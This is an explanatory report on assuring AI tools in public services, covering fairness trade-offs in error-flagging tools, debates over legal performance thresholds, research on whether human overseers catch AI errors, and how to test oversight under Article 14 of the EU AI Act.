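How much this matters depends on what the labels are used for. The same five topics were the most common under every setup, so any setup would have given a minister a fair idea of what MPs ask about. The two largest topics swapped places under three setups, which would be a problem for anyone ranking topics by size. Small topics could almost disappear. For the 60 sampled questions about public lands, 440 of the 480 labels from the eight setups disagreed with the human coding.

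The exact percentages apply to one task and one ageing model. Yorke tested 17 setups, but lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, and has usable results for only eight. She ran the unchanged repeats about five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have altered the model in between, so it is hard to say how much of the variation came from the setups. Newer models may well do better, but dropping disputed cases will inflate the score of any model that does worse on them.

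### What official documents ask for

In the second half of the study, Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services, including laws, guidance and strategies. Both sets call for testing and human oversight, but mostly leave the reference answers, measures and acceptance thresholds to whoever runs the tests. The UK documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI, while the EU documents assign more of the testing to providers.

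Some of the guidance covers problems like those in Yorke's experiment. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. The AI Act requires consistent performance, but the provisions she cites do not specify a statistic for agreement between runs. She found no guidance specifically on the effect of dropping disputed cases.

In an example from a UK testing framework, a system meets the threshold if reviewers judge more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. Yorke's scores measure how often outputs match a human label, which is not the same as acceptability, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the default setup would miss an 80 per cent target by more than ten points on the full set of questions, and by only one point after the exclusions.

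Yorke proposes, but has not tried out, a short record to accompany each assessment, listing the model version and setup, the cases left out, any changes in individual answers, and the properties nobody tested. Her analysis covers what the documents call for, not what public bodies do, and it leaves out guidance from individual EU countries. She used AI tools to help code the documents and checked every entry, but she reports no measure of agreement with a second coder.

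### Why a tool can't always be fair in every sense

Suppose a government department uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 benefit applications for errors, with 5,000 from each of two groups. Errors appear in 4 per cent of group A's applications and 2 per cent of group B's. In both groups the tool finds 60 per cent of the errors, and 40 per cent of its flags are right, so it performs equally well for both on two reasonable measures.

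| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Applications with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Errors the tool finds | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 180 | 90 |
| Applications without an error | 4,800 | 4,900 |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 3.75% | 1.84% |

A blameless applicant in group A is about twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The department could correctly say that a flag means the same thing for both groups, while the applicant could correctly say that people who made no mistake face different odds of being flagged depending on their group.

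Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that explains the gap:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of blameless applicants whom the tool flags.
- p is the prevalence, or the share of all applications that contain an error.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. This is another name for precision.
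- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of errors that the tool finds. This is another name for recall. Chouldechova writes it as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the share of errors the tool misses.

The number of correct flags is the number of errors multiplied by TPR, the share of errors the tool finds. If 40 per cent of flags are right, there are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 wrong flags for each correct one, which is the middle term of the formula. The first term converts the result into the share of blameless applicants who are wrongly flagged. For group A this gives (0.04 / 0.96) × 1.5 × 0.6 = 3.75 per cent, and for group B (0.02 / 0.98) × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.84 per cent.

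Since PPV and TPR are the same for both groups, only p can make their false positive rates differ. If p differs between the groups, the rates will differ too, unless the tool never flags anything wrongly or finds no errors.

The department could equalise the false positive rates by giving up something else. If it kept 40 per cent of flags correct and lowered group A's false positive rate to 1.84 per cent, the tool would find only about 59 of that group's 200 errors instead of 120. If it instead raised group B's rate to 3.75 per cent, the tool could still find 60 per cent of the errors, but it would flag about 94 more blameless people in group B without helping group A. A more accurate tool would narrow the gap but would not close it as long as some flags were wrong.

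COMPAS caused a dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. In the data Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so the program could not have met both standards. "Reoffended" here means arrested again, so the difference may partly reflect whom the police arrest. The benefits department would need to check its 4 and 2 per cent for the same problem, because investigators may have looked harder at group A in the past.

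Jacobs and Wallach regard such disputes as disagreements about what fairness means, and want people to debate them openly as questions of value instead of leaving them implicit in the mathematics. The consequences of a flag also matter. A gap of two percentage points may be tolerable if a flag leads to a five-minute check, but not if it stops someone's payments for months. Amsterdam had to weigh questions like these for Smart Check, its tool for screening welfare applications.

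### Should the law set the numbers?

Broadly, either a public authority or the organisation that builds or uses the system has to set the acceptance threshold. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue for a public authority. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl want AI regulators to set a similar maximum failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether the system passes.

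A fixed number would hold competing firms to the same standard, and a regulator could enforce it by repeating the test. It would also give the value judgement to a public body that has to answer for it. Levy and Perl object that most providers now certify themselves with no such number to meet.

But how useful a number is depends on what it measures. The invented benefits tool makes 390 mistakes in 10,000 applications: 270 wrong flags and 120 missed errors, so it is 96.1 per cent accurate. A tool that never flags anyone would miss all 300 errors and still be 97 per cent accurate. A law that required 96.5 per cent accuracy would therefore ban the first tool, which finds 180 of the errors, and allow the second, which finds none.

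Levy and Perl's own test has a similar weakness. It takes inputs that a system already classifies correctly, changes them slightly at random, and estimates how often the answer becomes wrong. This measures one kind of robustness. It would not reveal that a hiring tool selects for the wrong qualities, and it deliberately leaves out malicious attacks. Very low failure rates are also hard to prove by testing alone. About 300 independent trials without a failure can show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 100 trials. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion trials would take about three billion.

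The right performance threshold also depends on how a system is used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across everything the AI Act covers.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) favours management-based regulation, in which the law requires each firm to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, and keep records that regulators or auditors can inspect. Firms know their systems better than regulators do, and AI has too many uses for one set of rules. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they were written for. If a regulator bans race as an input, for example, a model may still discriminate by race if it uses postcodes.

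Some evidence from other fields supports this approach. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after similar rules for food safety. But Coglianese and Crum admit that good results are "never guaranteed". Cases of food poisoning also seem easier to count than wrongly rejected job applicants, who may never learn that a machine made a mistake. Regulators may therefore find it harder to tell whether a firm's plan for its AI is working.

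The main objection is that an organisation may choose the number that suits it. British police faced such a choice over their software for searching custody photographs. After learning in September 2024 that the software was biased, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the score required for it to suggest a match. Wilding and Boffey report that this greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

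Tests had measured the bias, and the police knew how many leads they were losing, but no one could work out from those figures how many leads were worth one wrongly suspected person. The police stood to gain from the lower setting, while the people it wrongly matched were harmed and had no say. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, says trained officers carefully review the results before anyone acts on them. It has also bought a replacement algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias.

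The two camps partly agree. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed performance tests for narrow tasks, such as braking in a car, and Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system. Public authorities should probably set the threshold when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure. For a hiring or benefits tool, it seems more sensible to make the organisation choose its measures and thresholds before testing, publish its reasons, and defend its choices to someone who does not profit from the result.

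The AI Act does not take that last step for most high-risk uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the forthcoming European standards to leave the hard choices to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. In that case, some providers may find out whether their threshold was acceptable only when an authority investigates them.

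## Do people who oversee AI systems catch the errors?

The case for human oversight depends on three assumptions: people notice mistakes that tests miss, they can step in before a mistake does harm, and their presence means someone is accountable for the outcome. When a police force or hospital defends an imperfect system by pointing to its trained reviewers, it relies on at least the first two.

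### What 41 policies assume

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on American tools that predict risk in criminal justice and child welfare. He found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can carry out the oversight they require. When they do mention research, they usually warn that people rely too much on machines.

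Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Green objects that a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses, so these rules often change nothing. An organisation can also avoid the rules by adding someone who approves every decision.

Another fourteen stress that staff must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but they suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh other information.

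Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that human oversight is assumed not to work until an agency shows by experiment that it does. The agency would also have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. It would test the oversight on members of the public in a laboratory, then on practitioners, and keep monitoring overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the algorithm went into use.

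His survey predates the final AI Act, which still does not require this evidence. The survey covers governments rather than companies, although much of the research he cites would apply to both.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the overseer fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, the overseer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Experts are susceptible too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

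Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system's design to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system's work.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot the machine's mistakes. She called this "an impossible task". Staff may also lose the skills they need to take over, because they no longer practise them.

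Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, makes the difficulty easier to see. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, for whom the signal is a bad output. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they object. The standard formulas are:

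d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

- d′ is sensitivity, and c is the criterion.
- H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags.
- F is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags by mistake.
- z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. One overseer flags 80 per cent of the wrong outputs and 20 per cent of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68 and a response criterion (c) of 0. She catches 40 errors but also objects to 190 correct outputs. A colleague with the same d′ and a c of 0.8 catches 26 errors and objects to 48 correct outputs. He can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones as well as she can, but he needs stronger evidence before he objects, perhaps because his manager complains about delays.

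Now suppose the provider improves the system until only five outputs in 1,000 are wrong. If the first overseer works as before, she catches four of the five errors and objects to 199 correct outputs. About 98 per cent of her objections are now mistaken, and most people would start objecting less. Improving the system can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), two analysts with different decision tools can produce identical results even though the tools push them towards different criteria. Measuring their accuracy, or how often they agree with the AI, would not reveal this difference.

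### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

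One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, examined generative AI using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some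 of the figures may be wrong. Still, the results match the earlier ones, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

The evidence on explanations is less clear. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI's output came with explanations. Those gains don't necessarily mean people caught more errors, because people can also score higher by agreeing more often with a good system. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

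Most participants in these experiments were doing a task with AI help, which differs somewhat from watching a system for faults. Average performance is also a poor measure of how well people prevent rare disasters. A hospital might accept slightly lower overall accuracy from an overseer who stops the one output in a thousand that would kill a patient. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person and a machine together must be safer than either alone. As AI improves, people will more often be the weaker partner, the situation in which the 2024 analysis found losses.

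### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested oversight of discriminatory AI with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The team first recruited 528 people as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire for the adding task or to lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed or how much that applicant had repaid.

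Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had. With the generic AI, the screen also showed a separate grade for each applicant's gender and nationality.

Participants chose the applicant the AI recommended most strongly only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Lenders with the generic AI got back an average of 109.8 units for every 100 they lent, against 109.1 for lenders without AI. Following every recommendation would have returned 119.8. That figure probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers had trained it on data from the same 528 applicants.

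So these professionals showed little automation bias in the usual sense. They ignored much of the AI's useful advice, yet its biases still affected their choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, reports that professionals without AI slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to favour men and choose fewer Italians.

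The AI's effect on nationality bias looks more certain than its effect on gender bias. In one part of their 2025 report, Gaudeul and colleagues say the generic AI mainly offset an existing preference for women, although male professionals became biased against women. Even with the fair AI, German professionals remained biased against Italians.

Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they relied on the AI did not follow it more often than others did. Participants given the discriminatory AI rated its fairness no lower than other participants rated that of the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them what it did. An assurer who only interviews overseers could therefore be misled.

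The task was artificial, because few real recruiters choose staff from six facts and a grade. The participants also criticised the choice of facts. But they were experienced professionals with money at stake, and they had more warning about the AI's bias than most overseers will get.

### Wrong outputs and unfair outputs

There is often no test that can prove an output unfair in the way a later scan can prove a diagnosis wrong, because unfairness may only appear when someone compares many cases.

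The invented benefits tool from the previous section flagged 3.75 per cent of blameless applicants in group A and 1.84 per cent in group B. A caseworker who reviewed 100 blameless applicants from each group would expect about four flags in group A and two in group B, a difference that could easily be chance. She would need to review about 1,200 from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. She would also need to see the applicants the tool did not flag, whose cases she may never receive.

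HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the same difficulty in a University of Washington hiring experiment. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose first without AI, then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. Any three of the four qualified candidates would make a defensible shortlist, so someone checking a single list could not call it a mistake.

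A recruiter who reviews one CV at a time usually cannot see discrimination, so Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness to the people who review results over days or weeks. A recruiter can still object when the tool shows that it marked someone down for maternity leave. But in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the gender grade was on the screen and many professionals apparently did not object.

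People may also disagree about which outputs are unfair, because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, list this as one of the obstacles to testing oversight. Without agreement, nobody can calculate how many unfair outputs an overseer caught.

The AI Act does not fully settle who decides what counts as an error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe that overseers seem to be responsible for checking a system against the accuracy its provider expects. They ask whether an overseer at the deployer would also have to accept the provider's idea of fairness. If the right answer is disputed, it is hard to show that automation bias led someone to the wrong one. For now, they think expert testimony is probably the only workable way to prove that it did.

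### Can overseers step in?

An overseer who notices a problem must also be able to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) links effective intervention to understanding the system and having real influence over what happens.

Some overseers have no power to change how a system is used. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

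Others have formal authority to overrule the system but hesitate to use it. They may fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. The Joint Research Centre also interviewed 13 of its participants. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI.

American judges have plenty of authority, but the evidence suggests a different problem. Green cites studies in several jurisdictions where judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

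A judge has to consider things that the score leaves out, so overriding it may be correct. Overriding it more often for people of one race is harder to defend. The number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight, because an overseer can disagree with a system often and still make the decisions worse. Some official guidance nonetheless treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign of rubber-stamping.

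### Who takes the blame?

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

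The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility because they chose to put such a system into use. In his view, oversight policies let organisations take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame a junior employee when it fails. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as merely a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations.

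In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it can't change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

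Having a named overseer may still help the person affected, who can ask the overseer for a second look, if the overseer can change the result. If the overseer can't, the organisation has identified someone to blame without making anyone responsible for the system.

Even perfect oversight would not resolve an objection to the use of a system, rather than to its errors, like the one to Clearview AI. Green worries that better oversight could make such systems harder to challenge.

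### When oversight helps

People do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Researchers at HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, argue from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable for ambiguous loan applications.

Overseers need enough time to catch errors. The EDPS notes that a person can rescue a self-driving car only if there is enough time to react and the controls make it easy to intervene. The two recruiters in the earlier example, with 50,000 applications a month, could be excellent judges of character and still miss nearly every error. Overseers also need authority, for the reasons above, including protection when they overrule the system in good faith.

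Overseers also need their own information, because a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has little basis for doubting it. A caseworker who has spoken to the family, for example, may have information the model lacks. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those studies may also have differed in other ways.

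The evidence on feedback is weaker. The hiring and lending professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and people seem unlikely to improve without knowing this. But practice alone may not be enough. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of it and using it for several rounds.

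The legal scholar Johann Laux argues that institutions should allow for the possibility that overseers will fail, through lack of competence or bad incentives. He calls this institutionalised distrust and takes the idea from democracy, which does not depend on every official being wise or honest. People tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, so ineffective oversight can lead them to trust a system they shouldn't.

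This could mean requiring overseers to give reasons, having someone else review their decisions, and rotating them before habits set in. It focuses more than Green's proposal does on limiting the damage from failures that no experiment predicted. The two are compatible, and an organisation with the resources should probably do both.

The AI Act already contains one rule of this kind. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This should catch some errors that one tired reviewer would miss, though less reliably if both reviewers see the same confident suggestion first. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and a wrong match in those areas can lead to someone being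 detained.

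## How can an assurer test whether human oversight works?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it sets no test for whether they do, so an assurer has to work out what evidence would satisfy each clause. Documents can supply some of this evidence. To get the rest, someone has to show overseers wrong outputs and record what happens.

### Article 14, clause by clause

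The invented benefits department from earlier sections uses a tool to flag applications that may contain errors. In this example, the tool counts as high-risk, and caseworkers review every flag before the department acts on it.

The first paragraph of *Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A specification can show that oversight features exist, but to find out whether they help, an assurer would watch caseworkers use the real screen at their normal pace.

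Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider's other precautions. The assurer can take each remaining risk from the provider's risk file and ask who would notice it, what they would see, and whether they could act in time. For example, a wrong flag might delay a family's payment. If caseworkers see the flag only after the payment has stopped, they cannot prevent that harm, however good their judgement is.

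Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some measures into the product and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. Here the most useful evidence may be a comparison of the time needed for reviews with the hours on the staff rota. The tool produces 450 flags for every 10,000 applications, so if a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes 150 hours.

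Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Overseers must be able to | Evidence from documents | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Training records and the provider's instructions | The assurer introduces a fault, such as a missing income field, and records who reports it |
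| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen or in training | Some caseworkers see an error-free application with a flag and others see it without one; the assurer compares how many think it contains an error |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a flag means | Caseworkers estimate how many flags in 100 are right (the answer is 40) |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Written authority to overrule the tool | Caseworkers overturn wrong flags, and the corrected decision reaches the payment system |
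| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop function and a procedure for using it | A drill times the shutdown and checks what happens to applications already in the queue |

Awareness of automation bias is difficult to prove because it is a state of mind. The Act asks providers only to enable that awareness, but in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. They think deployers probably share the duty, since deployers control workload and training. If overseers rely too much on the system, a regulator could treat that as evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make them aware.

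However, the regulator would need more than one bad decision to show this, because a caseworker who accepts a wrong flag may have been biased or just made an ordinary mistake. Staging an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts examine what the overseers were told about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. For instance, a caseworker who confirmed 40 flags in ten minutes can hardly have read the applications.

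They also point out that, because over-reliance is the only psychological bias the Act names, a provider may be tempted to design a system whose overseers object too often. A test should therefore count the correct outputs that overseers overturn as well as the incorrect ones they accept.

### Two people for every face match

Paragraph 5 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

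Two names in a log do not show that two people judged a match separately. An assurer could test this by giving pairs of reviewers matches known to be wrong. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, accepts 20 per cent of wrong matches. If their judgements were independent, both would accept the same wrong match only 4 per cent of the time. If this happened 15 per cent of the time, the second reviewer would be adding little, perhaps because they could see the first one's answer.

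The exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum isn't automatic, so an assurer should ask which law the authority relies on to call the rule disproportionate. Even when the exception removes the second check, the rest of Article 14 still applies, and the assurer has more reason to test the one remaining reviewer.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall between a simple checklist and a full experiment. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

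Such a list takes little effort to use and is good at finding safeguards that are missing altogether. For example, an auditor can discover without an experiment that an office has no way to switch its tool off. But an office can pass every item while its caseworkers miss most of the errors. Adding items helps only up to a point, since auditors could keep adding them indefinitely, for example on the skills each overseer needs or how long they may work without a break.

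In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record which bad outputs they notice, whether they intervene, and whether their overrides are correct. Researchers can also compare arrangements. For example, the benefits department could ask half its caseworkers to write down their own view before they see the tool's flag. If this raised the share of wrong flags they caught from 50 to 70 per cent, the researchers would need about 93 wrong flags under each arrangement for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

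Experiments are expensive and need people who know how to run studies with human participants, such as psychologists. The results may not apply to another office, and they may go out of date when the provider updates the system or experienced staff leave. There is no agreed rule on how often to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues worry about small firms in particular, which can't easily afford compliance staff. They also warn that without concrete standards, a firm could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

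As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results are unclear. But an office where oversight is failing can still clearly pass a checklist. It might be better to choose the test based on the stakes. An experiment is probably justified when a wrong flag stops someone's income, but hardly when it leads to a five-minute phone call.

Laux and Ruschemeier describe empirical testing as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standard-setters will want to require such costly testing for every high-risk system. Their alternative is a checklist of known causes and remedies that psychologists verify against current research. This would improve on a generic list, but it still would not show how many errors a particular group of caseworkers catches.

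### The draft European standard

European standard-setters are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which could answer some of these questions. It was split from a larger draft that also covered logging and transparency. The German standards institute DIN published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free, and the full draft costs €105.20 or more.

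The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. These can fail in different ways, so they need different tests. Retrospective review happens after the system has produced its output, so the assurer would check whether reviewers look at enough cases and can still undo any harm. Alert-triggered intervention depends on the alarm, so the important test is a case where the system is wrong but no alarm sounds. Continuous monitoring needs a long test, because overseers who do well for twenty minutes may do badly after three hours.

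Other clauses cover how quickly an overseer has to react, what to do if overseers are overloaded, and systems where intervening in real time is technically impossible. The draft also distinguishes four functions for intervening, and an assurer could test each one at the benefits department. A caseworker disregards a flag by deciding the application without it, overrides the flag by entering a different result, and reverses it by undoing a decision that has already taken effect. The fourth function brings the system to a safe state, which for this tool might mean that applications go to staff in the ordinary way and payments continue.

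The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause goes further than the wording of Article 14. Both clauses share a single page with the start of the next topic, so the draft probably leaves most of the method to whoever runs the test. For remote biometric identification, it has clauses on blocking unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

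According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A deployer that buys a finished product will therefore find less in the document about its own staffing, except where the provider has specified measures for the deployer to carry out.

A provider that follows the draft does not yet gain a presumption of compliance. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reported that the first AI Act standard to reach the EU's Official Journal, in October 2026, was EN 18286 on quality management. ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, was also unfinished in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

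The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted an exceptional measure to speed up work on AI. It lets them skip the formal vote on a draft if the public enquiry goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with the oversight draft, anyone who complained that its testing clause was too weak may have to wait for the second edition. In late November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

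### What the British and Spanish authorities recommend

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. On its *Human review* page, the ICO expects organisations to have a written test plan that covers the criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error, but lets them set the numbers.

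The ICO also expects a log of every override and the reason for it, a manageable caseload, and reviewers who are independent and can influence senior managers. Organisations should have a way to review decisions again, in case one reviewer consistently gets them wrong. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful.

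Evidence about human review also matters under EU data protection law. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

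Spain's AI supervisory agency goes further than the ICO on testing. In a non-binding guideline, AESIA (2025) recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people accept them. The deployer uses this mode before launch and in training. In one example, a tool for granting aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong, and enter the correct range.

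AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. It also recommends that systems record both what the AI proposed and what the person decided. Without both records, nobody can later work out how often the overseer disagreed with the AI or whether the disagreement was justified.

### A test for the benefits department

To test its caseworkers, the department first needs to know which flags are right. It could ask experienced investigators to examine a sample of flagged applications in full, without telling them what the caseworkers decided. The caseworkers review the same applications with their usual workload and time limits, and the assurer compares their decisions with the investigators' findings.

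Of the tool's 450 flags, 270 are wrong. Suppose the test shows that caseworkers overturn half of the wrong flags and a tenth of the right ones in both group A and group B.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 450 | 297 |
| Right flags | 180 | 162 |
| Wrong flags | 270 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 55% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged, group A | 3.75% | 1.88% |
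| Share of blameless applicants flagged, group B | 1.84% | 0.92% |
| Errors that get through | 120 | 138 |

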